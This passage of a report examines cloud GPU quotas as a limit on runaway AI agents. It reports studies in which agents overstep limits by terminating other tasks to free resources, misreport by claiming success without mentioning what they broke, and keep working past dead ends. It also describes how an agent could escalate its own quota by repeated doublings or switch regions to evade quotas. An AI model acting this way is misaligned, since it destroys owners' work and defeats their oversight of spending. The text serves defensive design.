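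New capacity may also arrive in large batches. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon was allegedly receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some sites weren't ready and had no electricity. When a site gets power, many GPUs could become usable in a short time, and an agent could use them under the customer's existing quota.

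An unused quota is therefore a poor sign of safety. A team could request a quota for B300 machines in the spring, fail to get any machines, and forget about the quota. If the quota is still in place in December, the agent's next launch request might succeed.

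## How do providers decide on requests for more quota?

Automated systems decide many requests, sometimes within seconds, and the provider's staff review others. The criteria disclosed by AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft mostly concern the account's history and the supply of hardware. Machines started by a runaway agent add to that history in the same way as machines the customer wanted.

### AWS: a desired value and sometimes a support case

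A program requests more quota from AWS by calling the RequestServiceQuotaIncrease API. According to AWS's *request_service_quota_increase*, the call must include the service, the quota's code and the desired value. It has no field for a reason or a budget. A customer who wants to run one 8-GPU machine would send `ec2`, `L-417A185B` (the on-demand quota for the P family) and 192, the number of vCPUs.

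A language model can easily prepare such a request. *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026), a prompt hosted on AWS's site for startups, has a model ask what the customer needs, find the right quota code and write the command.

AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* explains that AWS usually approves smaller increases automatically and sends larger ones to its support staff, who can grant all, part or none of the increase. It gives no figure for what counts as small. In sample output from AWS, a request to raise a quota from 5 IP addresses to 10 became a support case about four seconds after it arrived. The sample is from 2019, but it suggests that staff may review even modest increases.

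A program can follow the request by checking its status.

| AWS status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| PENDING | AWS is reviewing the request |
| CASE_OPENED | AWS has opened a support case |
| APPROVED | AWS has approved the increase |
| DENIED or NOT_APPROVED | The quota system can't approve the increase, and the customer should contact Support |
| CASE_CLOSED | The support case is over, and the correspondence gives the outcome |
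| INVALID_REQUEST | The request names a resource with an invalid identifier |

The status CASE_CLOSED can follow an approval or a refusal, so a program that receives it has to read the correspondence or check the applied quota again to determine the outcome.

Customers can also tell AWS not to open a support case by setting the optional SupportCaseAllowed field to false. AWS then marks the request as not approved, presumably unless it qualifies for automatic approval. AWS's *CreateSupportCase* (2019) describes a call that opens a case for a pending request.

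AWS advises customers to request enough vCPUs for their current use, their planned use, and a buffer of 10–30%. A customer who runs 64 vCPUs and plans to add 112 would therefore request 194 to 229, and a runaway agent could use the buffer too.

AWS also asks which machine types the customer plans to use, but the answer isn't binding, because the approved quota covers the whole family of machines. In an example from AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a customer who requests 272 vCPUs to test H100 and A100 machines can later switch to a B200 machine without asking again.

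AWS warns that an increase may need a couple of days to take effect. Jamison says 15 minutes to 48 hours is typical, and TU Delft, a Dutch university, tells its AWS users to expect less than one working day. Some customers wait much longer. One reported in *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models* (2026) that two support cases were still unassigned after 16 days.

### Google Cloud: a preferred value and a granted value

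To request more quota on Google Cloud, the customer creates a record called a QuotaPreference. The record includes the service, the quota and the preferred value, along with details such as the region and GPU model. It also has fields for a justification and a contact email address. Google Cloud's sample request is for 100 H100 GPUs in one region, with the justification "My justification."

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas API overview*, Google adds the granted value to the request's record, and a field named `reconciling` is true while the evaluation continues. If a customer asks for 8 GPUs, a granted value of 4 with `reconciling` set to false means that Google has made its final decision and approved half the request.

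Google Cloud says automated systems evaluate most requests. It says the human reviewers who handle some requests also follow criteria but can consider a customer's circumstances. When a request needs review, Google emails the customer to acknowledge it and emails again with the decision. A request that covers many quotas can take longer to review.

Several customers with a GPU quota of 0 have reported automatic refusals. The user in *Unable to increase GPU quota* couldn't raise the quota in the console, and also tried the command line but got the automatic reply "We cannot grant the preferred quota at this moment." The user had asked for one GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month, at an estimated cost of $35 to $140.

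A paid account doesn't guarantee access to a GPU. *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?* describes a paying customer who got a console message that their usage history made them ineligible, with a suggestion to contact Sales. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes a student who had a paid account and passed an identity check but still couldn't get one T4. After nearly three days, Google's billing support sent the student to the sales team, as the original error message had recommended.

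A long billing history may not be enough either. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, the user miend had one, but Google still refused the requests automatically, and its sales team said it couldn't help because the project was personal. These posts don't show how often Google refuses, since customers who get a GPU without trouble have little reason to write about it.

A developer who wanted to use Claude models through Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, reported in *Quota Increase Instantly Denied After Request* that Google denied every request for more quota within seconds. The developer was using free trial credit, which may have contributed to the denials.

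### Azure: quick decisions, tickets and shared quota

Microsoft usually decides within a few minutes on requests to raise what it calls adjustable quotas, which include the vCPU quotas for machine families. The customer enters either a new limit or a target usage percentage, from which Azure calculates the limit. If a subscription is using all 20 of its vCPUs, a target of 50% would mean a new limit of 40. Because this calculation is based on current usage, any machines that a runaway agent has launched raise the new limit.

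If Microsoft refuses an increase, the customer can open a support request for an engineer to review. Some quotas temporarily can't be increased, and Microsoft says the quickest solution may be to try another machine series or region. Changing a quota labeled "non-adjustable", such as the number of virtual machines, always requires a support request, which support staff may be able to grant.

Large customers can also move quota between subscriptions without asking Microsoft. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes a feature that lets Enterprise Agreement customers pool quota across several subscriptions. A new group starts with a limit of 0. The customer raises it by transferring unused quota from member subscriptions or by requesting an increase for the group, and can then allocate the quota to any member.

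Microsoft's *Submit an Azure Quota Group limit increase request* gives the example of a group that already has 10 cores from one of its subscriptions. The customer requests a limit of 50. Microsoft approves the request and adds 40 cores, so the group has 50 to allocate.

Group requests go through the same checks as ordinary ones, and Microsoft rejects them if capacity is low, but transfers between subscriptions don't need its approval. If a company has ten subscriptions, each with the default quota of 350 vCPUs for a machine family in one region, and nine are idle, it could move their quota to the tenth. An agent could run 3,500 vCPUs there, assuming the regional total rises too. At the earlier price of $0.05 per vCPU-hour, the most it could spend there would rise from $420 to $4,200 a day.

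Transferring quota into the agent's subscription would leave the company's total quota unchanged. But if the company set up that subscription to keep the agent's quota small, the transfer would remove that protection. To prevent this, the company has to control who can make such transfers.

### What counts for or against a request

Google discloses two of its criteria, resource availability and how long the customer has used Google Cloud. It keeps the others secret, saying this is fair to customers and prevents attempts to manipulate the process. Some of AWS's criteria appear in replies to customers. The reply in *New AWS India account* mentions the impact on services and the potential for abuse. Jamison says AWS may deny a GPU request because the account has too little usage history or the requested increase is too large.

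A hardware shortage can override every other factor in the decision. Google says it sometimes can't raise a quota above a certain value in a particular region. A request that fails during a shortage may therefore succeed a few months later, even if nothing about the customer has changed.

Google describes its use of payment and abuse records most openly for a different quota, the number of projects a customer may have. Google Cloud's *Project quota requests* lists past usage and past penalties for abuse among the factors in Google's decision. Google may also ask for an advance payment, which it credits towards later charges and which can't be made with free trial credit. Google typically handles requests within two business days. An agent that creates projects to get around its other quotas would face this review only after using up the customer's project quota.

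AWS sometimes asks customers to use more of their current quota before it will raise it. In *Quota Increase rejected due to low account usage*, a 2026 question on AWS's re:Post forum, a customer with a quota of 0 simultaneous calls in a phone service said AWS Support had told them to use 90% of that quota first. Support then suggested using other AWS services to build up the account's usage. A reply called the situation unusual.

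Usage also matters for Bedrock. A reply in *New AWS account has 0 Amazon Bedrock quotas in all regions* quotes AWS documentation that gives priority to customers whose traffic uses up their existing quota. According to *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models*, AWS later closed five requests from the user whose cases had sat for 16 days, each time advising them to use other AWS services more and build a consistent pattern over at least one billing cycle. The user objected that they were only asking for the published default.

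The startup Ziva describes being refused a quota increase in *16 days, 4 channels, no AWS Bedrock quota fix*. AWS had limited it to 10 requests a minute on Claude Haiku, while the default was 10,000. Ziva asked for the default in May 2026, and AWS refused four days later because it wanted to see a longer period of usage. Ziva asked how many months of usage or dollars of spending would be enough but didn't get a number. It couldn't ask for a smaller increase either, because AWS's tool rejected any value below the default.

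If an agent forgets to shut down a single m8g.xlarge, the machine takes up 80% of a new account's default quota and costs $129 a month. This steady usage might help the account get more quota later, but AWS doesn't disclose its thresholds.

### When the provider files the request

AWS and Google Cloud can both request quota increases on a customer's behalf. AWS (2025) announced its version that November and described the adjustments as automatic and safe. If a customer turns on the Notify and Auto-Adjust mode, AWS files a request when usage passes 80% of a quota and again at 95%, according to its *Service Quotas Automatic Management*.

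AWS doesn't open a support case for automatic quota increase requests. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* says the approval process for these requests may have stricter criteria than the manual one and doesn't give detailed reasons for a refusal. A customer who is refused can still submit a manual request, which may succeed. Only some quotas support automatic adjustment, so the customer has to check the list in the AWS console to see whether an agent's vCPU quota is included.

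The feature didn't work in a test described in *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?* (Wittig, 2026). Wittig created 50 APIs to reach the quota in AppSync, an AWS service for connecting applications to data. AWS did not raise the quota, and Wittig was still waiting for an explanation when the article came out in January. AWS also took one to three hours to detect that a quota was full. The test covered only one quota, so vCPU quotas may behave differently, and AWS may have fixed the problem since.

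Google's version, the quota adjuster, checks whether peak usage has approached the quota and, if so, tries to raise it, typically by 10–20%. It is available only to projects, folders and organisations with enough usage history. If Google denies the increase, the customer can still request one manually. The adjuster never lowers a quota and doesn't change any quota that a customer has capped manually.

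The adjuster covers many of the quotas that could restrain an agent. Google's list includes regional CPUs, CPUs per machine family, GPUs per GPU family, the number of machines, and "GPUs (all regions)", the global quota that caps total GPUs across regions. When Google adds support for more quotas, the adjuster starts managing them in every project where it is already on.

If each increase is a fraction g of the current quota, the quota after n increases is:

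Q(n) = Q(0) × (1 + g)ⁿ

Raising a quota tenfold takes 13 steps of 20%, since 1.2¹² is about 8.9 and 1.2¹³ is about 10.7. With steps of 10%, it takes 25. A customer who files a manual request can ask for the whole increase at once. The DN42 account needed a quota of at least 240 vCPUs, which is 48 times the current AWS default and would take 22 steps of 20% to reach. A percentage increase also can't raise a quota of 0, so the adjuster is unlikely to get anyone their first GPU.

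Small quota increases still compound if nobody notices them. Google doesn't say how often the adjuster acts, but suppose it raises a quota of 100 vCPUs by 20% once a day and a runaway loop always uses the full quota. At $0.05 per vCPU-hour, the machines cost $120 on the first day and about $1,070 on the thirteenth. The total for the 13 days is about $5,820, compared with $1,560 if the quota had stayed at 100.

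AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* says customers can automate quota requests for critical workloads, but should test the automation carefully to avoid "runaway action such as a growth feedback loop". In such a loop, an agent fills its quota, the high usage triggers an increase, and the agent fills the new quota too. Automatic adjustment therefore makes little sense in an account where the quota is supposed to contain an agent.

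### Does the review protect the customer?

A refusal limits the customer's possible bill, and AWS sometimes gives that as the reason. In *Problem launching instance of EC2 server for GPU intensive applications*, a user wanted a GPU machine to stream 3D graphics to business clients. AWS Support declined the request, saying that approving it could lead to large fees. AWS gave Ziva a similar reason.

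The low limit on requests did protect Ziva from such a bill, although Ziva replied that it couldn't, because Bedrock charges by the token. If each request used 100,000 tokens at the earlier assumed price of $10 per million, it would cost $1, and 10 requests a minute would cost at most $600 an hour. The default of 10,000 requests a minute would allow up to $600,000 an hour, unless a token quota kept usage lower. But the low limit also blocked work that Ziva wanted. AWS had throttled 14% of Ziva's Haiku requests in the two weeks before Ziva asked for help.

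Quotas mostly protect new accounts and small customers. Providers have little evidence that these customers will pay or that they aren't using stolen cards, so it makes sense to be careful with them. An established company with a good payment record is a safer customer for AWS, which may approve its request for 192 GPU vCPUs without much trouble. But an agent could waste just as much money in that company's account, and the provider may be confident of collecting a $100,000 bill that the company never meant to run up.

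Judging requests by usage can favour a runaway agent over a careful customer who deletes idle machines. Under AWS's 90% test, the agent would look like the better candidate because it uses more of its quota.

A written justification gives a reviewer a little more information. In Rebelo's *Quota increase appeal*, an amateur 3D modeller had been refused an increase from 0, and the reply advised explaining the project, the choice of machine, and how long and how often it would run. Those details might have exposed the DN42 agent's oversized design. But an agent can explain all of this convincingly, especially if it has misunderstood the task and really does plan to use the machines. On Google Cloud, whoever files the request through the API also supplies the contact address, so Google's questions might go to the agent instead of its owner.

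A reviewer could solve this by asking the owner. TU Delft describes a similar check for quota changes that cost money, such as an increase for reserved instances. AWS contacts the university before applying the change, and the university contacts the user, so someone who knows the project can refuse. In their general guides, the providers don't promise such a check for ordinary vCPU requests, so a customer who wants one has to build it into the agent's permissions.

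A slow review may help even if the reviewer can't recognise a runaway agent. If AWS takes two days to answer, a new account can spend at most about $146 on m8g.xlarge machines in the meantime, and its owner has two days to notice that something is wrong. This delay is far longer than the one API throttling provides. Automatic approval removes it, and so does a reply within minutes, which is how quickly Azure usually answers.

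## What do agents do when a quota blocks them?

No published study seems to have measured how AI agents react to a cloud provider's quota error. The closest evidence is a test in which agents needed a resource that another task had used up. They deliberately interfered with the other task in 51% of those runs. In other experiments, agents kept working at a dead end long after they had enough information to stop, though many stopped sooner when they had a tool to ask a person for help.

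### What the agent sees

When a launch is refused, the agent gets a short text, usually a code and a sentence or two. The AWS codes below come from AWS's list of EC2 errors, the Google codes from Google Cloud's *Errors when creating VMs*, and the Azure codes from Microsoft's *Resolve errors for resource quotas* and its guides to allocation failures and throttling.

| | Quota is full | Too many requests | No free hardware |
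|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | VcpuLimitExceeded or InstanceLimitExceeded | RequestLimitExceeded | InsufficientInstanceCapacity |
| Azure | OperationNotAllowed or ResourceQuotaExceeded | HTTP 429, "Too Many Requests" | AllocationFailed or ZonalAllocationFailed |
| Google Cloud | QUOTA_EXCEEDED, with HTTP 429 | RESOURCE_OPERATION_RATE_EXCEEDED, for creating disks or machines from one snapshot too often | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED |
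| Suitable response | Stop and report, or use a smaller machine if the task allows it | Wait, then retry | Wait, or try another zone or machine type that the owner has approved |

Google returns HTTP status 429 when a quota is used up, while Azure returns it for throttling. According to *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026), the retry policies in providers' libraries and workflow engines treat 429 as temporary and retry after a wait. A program that checks only the status code would therefore wait for a used-up Google quota to clear.

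On Azure, a quota error can be nested inside a more general one. In Varma's case, the quota refusal had the outer code InvalidTemplateDeployment. Microsoft says the same code can appear when a machine type isn't available to the subscription, so an agent has to read the inner message to tell the two apart.

Client software can automatically retry after capacity errors as well as throttling. The sample message in AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InsufficientInstanceCapacity errors* includes "reached max retries: 4". If the agent then tries five more times, its software could send 25 more requests, with an initial request and four retries each time.

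Some messages also contain advice. The AWS refusal in *i need more vcpu for g2.2xlarg* includes a link for requesting a higher limit. Azure's ResourceQuotaExceeded message ends with "please delete some resources of this type before creating a new one". That is reasonable advice for the owner of the resources, but an agent might delete them without knowing what they are for. None of the advice is to check whether anybody needs the new machine.

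Advice for one kind of limit can also be wrong for another. When a single request is for too many machines, AWS recommends splitting it, for example by turning a request for 15 machines into three requests for five each, but this won't get an agent past a vCPU quota.

For capacity errors, Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* suggests trying again later, then trying another region or zone, then changing the machine type, and finally switching to spot or flex-start. One of its examples replaces 80 machines of 224 vCPUs each with 160 machines of 128 vCPUs each. An agent that made this swap would get past the shortage with 14% more vCPUs than it first requested.

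### Seven reactions, from least to most risky

The order below is a judgement about how much a mistake could cost and how easily the owner could reverse it.

| Reaction | Main risk | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | The task waits for a person | Nothing to reverse |
| Retry the same launch | Wasted model calls, and a launch at an unexpected time if room appears | Terminate the machine |
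| Choose a smaller machine | The job runs slowly or runs out of memory | Terminate the machine |
| Try another region | Spending under a second quota, where the owner may not look | Find the machine and terminate it |
| Request more quota | A higher cap that remains after the task ends | Get the quota lowered again |
| Use another service or provider | Spending that the instance quota doesn't count | Depends on the service, and some purchases are final |
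| Delete existing resources | Lost data and interrupted services | Often impossible |

Deleting a machine to free up quota can do far more harm than the blocked launch would have done. If an agent starts an m8g.xlarge that nobody wants, the owner can terminate it and lose only about $4 for each day it ran. If the agent instead deletes a machine that holds the only copy of a database, the data is permanently lost. The quota also gives the agent no reason to choose carefully, because deleting a 4-vCPU production server frees as much quota as deleting a forgotten 4-vCPU test machine.

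An agent that hits a vCPU quota can usually make room on AWS by stopping a machine, but on Azure it has to delete one. An AWS machine that boots from its host's own disk can't be stopped, so the agent can free its vCPUs only by terminating it. Customers can block this with termination protection, unless the agent has permission to turn the protection off.

A tight quota makes this conflict more likely when an agent shares an account with people, because their machines may be using the vCPUs the agent needs. If the agent has its own account, it can destroy only its own work when it deletes machines to make room.

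### Agents that take resources from other tasks

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when another task is already using a resource they need. It ran 17 models on 268 such conflicts, using three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). The agents had enough privileges to stop the existing task, but nobody had told them they could.

In one group of conflicts, called quota exhaustion, a limited pool had too little left for the new task. Agents deliberately interfered with the existing task in 51.0% of these runs. In 46.5% of the runs, the new task succeeded and the existing one failed. Deliberate interference ranged from 17.6% of runs for Claude Sonnet 5 to 75.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code.

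Across all types of conflict, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they interfered in 68.5% of those. When an agent told the user about the conflict, it left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time. In one run, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a GPU that a model server was using. It terminated the server and reported only that training was running.

This evidence is indirect because the tests took place in sandboxes on a single computer, where an agent can kill a process with one command, and only ten cases involved GPUs. A cloud agent would need permission to terminate machines, and it would have alternatives the sandbox lacked, such as launching in another region. The results show that many current models will break something to get past a full resource, but Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, so 51.0% isn't an estimate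 of how often agents would delete cloud machines.

### Agents that keep trying

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that the agents couldn't finish without outside help. In some tasks the agent couldn't edit the source code, and in others it had no disk space. A full quota is a similar obstacle if the agent can't raise it or free up capacity.

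On average, the eight models had enough evidence to recognise the obstacle after 7.5 steps, then made 38.9 more tool calls. They used all 80 allowed steps in 34.0% of runs. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, that share fell to 6.7% and the average number of extra calls fell to 17.5. Unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords, fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%.

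An agent that keeps trying after a quota blocks it can spend more on model calls than the blocked machine would have cost. If each extra call sends 50,000 tokens to a model at the earlier assumed price of $10 per million, 38.9 calls cost about $19, enough to run an m8g.xlarge for more than four days.

The hand-off tool worked better for some models than others. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one. In nine runs, GPT-5.6 Terra made the opposite mistake and handed off a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. An agent that did this with a capacity error would give up too early.

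*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) exposed agents to ordinary errors such as missing files. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs, the agents did something the researchers rated a medium or high safety risk, and they didn't report half of these cases to the user. In one scenario, the agent received an HTTP 429 error when it tried to fetch a file from a website. Agents based on GPT-5 tried to get around the restriction in 44 of 72 runs. The rate depended heavily on the harness, ranging from 2 of 18 runs in OpenAI's Codex to 17 of 18 in the HAL agent. This scenario involved a website's rate limit rather than a cloud quota, but an agent would see the same error code if it hit a Google quota.

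Smaller models may not retry even when they should. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested open models on temporary errors that a retry was expected to fix. Five of the six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

Woo and colleagues also found that it matters where an error appears in the conversation. They added a runtime note after the failed call, advising whether to retry, change the request or stop. On the ToolMaze benchmark, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark. A quota error would be hard to classify in this scheme, because a smaller machine might fit within the quota even if the requested one doesn't.

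### What cloud benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks of cloud work cover related problems but don't test what agents do when a quota blocks them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects 754 faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines. One group of 58 faults includes requests that exceeded the cluster's own quotas on CPU, memory or storage, which are separate from the cloud provider's quotas. Averaged across all fault types, eleven models found the right cause in 59% of cases on one test application and 49% on another. The models worked from saved snapshots, so they couldn't delete anything or raise a quota after diagnosing a fault.

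Tests of infrastructure code mostly catch mistakes that occur before an agent reaches a quota. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) analysed models' errors in writing configurations for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from code. Schema errors, such as invalid or missing arguments, made up 94.5% of the technical validation failures. A schema doesn't include the account's quotas, so a configuration can pass this check and still exceed a quota when the agent deploys it.

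In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), an agent using the Azure web console had to create three machines on the same virtual network. It kept getting the sequence of steps wrong until it reached the study's step limit. This is another case of an agent failing to stop by itself, but the study doesn't attribute the failure to a quota.

A direct test would give agents an account that has almost reached its quota and permission to launch and delete machines, then check what they had changed. For other tasks, *InfraBench* (2026) already checks whether stored data and neighbouring services are intact after the agent stops. There seem to be no published logs or issue reports showing what an agent does after it hits a provider's vCPU quota.

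Providers have begun to write instructions for this situation. AWS publishes skills, sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The directory *Aws Skills* lists one called agents-deploy, which covers diagnosing quota errors after a failed deployment. An agent that diagnoses the error correctly must still choose among the seven reactions. AWS's advice for VcpuLimitExceeded, in its list of error codes, is to increase the limit and try again.

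### SkyPilot: the tool chooses first

SkyPilot, an open-source tool that runs computing jobs on several clouds, automatically tries other regions and clouds when a launch fails. This helps during a GPU shortage, and it also gets around a quota that has been used up. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase* warns that users may run into QuotaExceeded and VcpuLimitExceeded errors, especially when they want H100 or A100 GPUs.

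An agent that launches machines through SkyPilot may not have to react to a quota error. If it requests one GPU machine and the quota is full in Virginia but not in Oregon, SkyPilot can launch the machine in Oregon and return a success. Because SkyPilot changes the region rather than the model, telling the model to stop at quota errors would have no effect in this case.

One such launch creates only one machine, but if an agent repeats the launch in a loop, SkyPilot can fill the quota in one region and continue in the next. In a new AWS account, this could raise the loop's daily spending on m8g.xlarge machines from about $4 in one region to the $73 calculated earlier for 17 regions. Customers can restrict SkyPilot to particular regions, but an agent that writes its own job settings could remove the restriction.

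SkyPilot can't help once every available quota is full. In that case, its guide tells users to request a quota increase and says the provider's review usually takes a few days.

### Telling an agent to stop and report

A customer could add an instruction like this one:

> If a launch fails because a quota is full, do not try another machine, region or service. Do not stop or delete anything, and do not request more quota. Report the full error, the machine you wanted and why you needed it, and list everything you have created. Then end the task.

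The list of existing resources matters because those machines keep costing money after the agent stops. Agents tend to leave out this kind of information. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 35.7% of the tickets gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, although nearly all described the obstacle fully. Throttling and capacity errors need a separate rule, such as three retries with pauses between them, or the agent may give up on a problem that would soon have cleared.

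The agent may not follow the instruction. Xie and colleagues tested a simpler one, asking agents to avoid affecting existing processes in a shared environment, and across all conflicts it reduced deliberate interference only from 57.1% to 49.9% of runs. A more specific instruction might work better, but that would need testing. The agent's report doesn't prove that it obeyed, either. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers the researchers audited, the agent reported success without mentioning the conflict or what it had done about it.

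Software around the model can enforce part of the rule. Chen and colleagues built a monitor that checked tool output for evidence of an obstacle and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. With it, Qwen3-Coder 30B's rate of accepted hand-offs rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A harness could go further and end the run when it detects a quota error, as long as it also recognises quota errors nested inside Azure's more general codes.

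To prevent deletion, the customer has to restrict the agent's permissions. If an AWS policy lets the agent terminate only machines it created, attempts to terminate any other machine fail with an UnauthorizedOperation error.

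## Should an agent be allowed to request or approve more quota?

An agent that creates machines shouldn't be able to raise its own quota without a person's consent. Letting it look up quotas and draft requests does little harm. But providers approve many requests automatically, so filing one can raise the quota without human review. Six doublings would take an agent's quota from 5 vCPUs to 320.

### Reading, drafting, filing and approving

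A customer can give an agent some of the powers involved in a quota increase and keep the rest.

| Power | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| Reading | Look up quotas, usage and earlier requests |
| Drafting | Write a request for a person to send |
| Filing | Send a request to the provider |
| Approving | Give the customer's own consent to a request |

Reading quotas helps an agent avoid launches that are bound to fail. It carries a small risk, because an agent that reads the quotas for every region also learns where it could launch more machines. An agent can draft a request for more quota without permission to change anything in the account.

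Approving a request here means consenting to it within the customer's organisation, as whoever pays the bill might. The provider still makes the final decision. But if the customer has no approval step and the provider decides automatically, an agent that files a request can in effect approve it. When AWS (2026) added quotas for its Security Agent, a service that tests software for vulnerabilities, it promised to approve eligible requests "without manual intervention".

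Azure customers can make approval a separate technical step by keeping spare cores in a quota group. Somebody then has to allocate cores to the agent's subscription before the agent can use them. According to Microsoft, a quota group inherits its read and write permissions from the management group, a container above subscriptions. An agent with permissions only for its own subscription therefore shouldn't be able to allocate cores to itself.

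### Google's quota tools for agents

Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud Quotas remote MCP server* describes a server that connects agents to Google's quota system. Enabling the Cloud Quotas API also enables the server. One of Google's example prompts is "Request a quota increase for NVIDIA L4 GPUs in us-central1 to 16." An agent might also need to request an increase in the global GPU quota before it could use all 16.

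Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* lists five tools, three of which only read quotas, past requests and settings. Of the other two, `create_quota_increase_request` files a request for more quota, and `update_quota_adjuster_settings` turns Google's automatic quota adjuster on or off for a project, folder or whole organisation. An agent that turns the adjuster on may not need to file requests itself.

In the filing tool, Google Cloud accepts any value from −1 upwards, and −1 means "unlimited", although Google can refuse the request.

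Google labels the tool for filing quota requests as neither read-only nor destructive. Agent software can use such labels to decide when to ask its user for permission, so a program that asks only before destructive actions would file a request without asking. Each request's record has an origin field, with values for the console and the quota adjuster but none for an agent. A customer who audits the requests later can tell which ones came from the agent only if the agent has its own identity.

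### AWS's quota agents

AWS's prompt library for startups includes an agent that can request more quota for its user. According to Jamison (2026) in *AWS Service Quota Agent*, it scans more than ten services, compares usage with the quotas, and predicts which quotas a customer would hit at a given scale. It can file requests through the Service Quotas API or a support case, and it asks for explicit confirmation before every action. AWS doesn't enforce that confirmation, because the agent's credentials must allow it to file requests and only its software makes it ask first.

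AWS also publishes quota skills for coding assistants, and *Getting started with Service Quotas Automatic Management* gives a command for finding them in the AWS catalogue.

A more independent agent appears in SkillsMP's *AWS Service Quota Increase Support*, a skill attributed to AWS's Trusted Advisor Tools, a GitHub repository to which AWS sends customers for sample code. The skill tells the agent to act as a "persistent butler" that runs on a schedule, checks quotas, files increases and follows up on them. The agent can't ask the customer anything during a run, so it relies on a file that describes the customer's business. It may file without confirmation only if all five of these conditions hold:

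1. The quota is adjustable.
2. No identical request is pending or recently closed.
3. The requested value is at most twice the current one.
4. The customer's file describes a workload that uses the service.
5. The file doesn't list the quota as sensitive.

If any condition fails, the agent writes a recommendation and waits for the customer.

None of the conditions is based on cost or high usage, and none sets a total. The skill's instructions even include flagging any quota still at or below the AWS default, so a customer who deliberately keeps a quota at 5 vCPUs needs to list it as sensitive.

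The agent also has to apply the rules correctly. In the skill's sample recommendation, the agent suggests raising a quota from 640 to 960 vCPUs and says this needs manual approval because it "exceeds 2× current value", but 960 is only 1.5 times 640. This mistake is harmless because it sends the decision to a person. If the agent instead judged an increase of more than 2× to be under the limit, it would send AWS a request that the customer never authorised.

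The skill has some sensible protections. The agent must not resubmit a request that AWS has refused, and it logs its requests so that the customer has a record. Its account has only basic support, so the agent can't read or answer AWS's follow-up questions, and the customer has to do that in the console. But AWS's reviewers may not realise they are dealing with an agent, because the request shows only the role that filed it.

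### From 5 vCPUs to 320 in six requests

The doubling rule limits each request but not the total. After n approved doublings, a quota that started at Q(0) is:

Q(n) = Q(0) × 2ⁿ

Six doublings would raise the quota from 5 vCPUs to 320, the first level large enough for the DN42 agent's 240-vCPU cluster. The most an agent could spend on m8g.xlarge machines in one region would rise from about $4 a day to $345. An agent that raised its quota this way in all 17 regions that AWS enables automatically could spend $5,859 a day.

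How long this takes depends on AWS. Jamison says an approval typically takes 15 minutes to 48 hours, so six in a row would take between 90 minutes and 12 days. AWS caps how many requests a customer can have active at once, according to AWS re:Post, but an agent that files one at a time is unlikely to reach that cap.

Asking in small steps may even improve the agent's chances of getting a large increase. For Bedrock quotas, Jamison says that AWS approves a doubling or tripling faster than a tenfold increase, which may need a support ticket with a justification. If an agent with a quota of 5 vCPUs asked for 320, a person would probably review the request, but six separate doublings would reach the same total and might each be approved.

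The effect of doubling a quota depends on where it starts. A quota of 0 stays at 0, as it does under the quota adjuster's percentage steps. But a single request to double a P-family quota of 192 vCPUs makes room for a second 8-GPU B300 machine, which costs another $3,418 a day.

A smaller multiplier slows quota growth. Cloud Custodian is an open-source tool that applies fixed rules to cloud accounts, without a language model. A sample rule in its *Account* requests a 25% increase whenever usage passes half of a quota. Raising a quota from 5 vCPUs to more than 240 would take 18 such increases.

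A total ceiling or a waiting period would change the result more. With a ceiling of M, the quota after n doublings is the smaller of M and Q(0) × 2ⁿ. The table assumes AWS grants every request immediately and that the agent always fills its quota in one region with m8g.xlarge machines.

| Rule | Quota after 35 days | Most the agent can spend in 35 days |
|---|---|---|
| No increases | 5 vCPUs | $151 |
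| Six doublings on the first day | 320 vCPUs | $12,062 |
| One doubling a week | 320 vCPUs | $2,322 |
| Doublings on the first day, up to a ceiling of 40 | 40 vCPUs | $1,508 |
| One doubling a week, up to a ceiling of 40 | 40 vCPUs | $1,116 |

With one doubling a week, the agent gets the sixth just as the 35 days end. The waiting period cuts spending by 81%, but the quota keeps growing and would reach 5,120 vCPUs after four more weeks. The wait is useful only if somebody checks the account in the meantime or the task is short. The DN42 agent had a one-week deadline, so a weekly limit would have allowed it two doublings at most, to 20 vCPUs, too few for even one of its 48-vCPU machines.

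The ceiling limits the agent even when nobody is monitoring it. It should apply to the total across all regions where the agent can file quota requests, since a ceiling of 40 vCPUs in each of 17 regions would still allow 680.

### The case for letting agents file

Reaching a quota can cause an outage. Jamison writes that startups hit limits when they scale up, often without warning. If a shop's traffic doubles on a Saturday night and its scaling software can't add machines, a two-day review of a quota increase comes too late. An agent that monitors usage continuously could request the increase days earlier. AWS recommends automating quota management for critical workloads.

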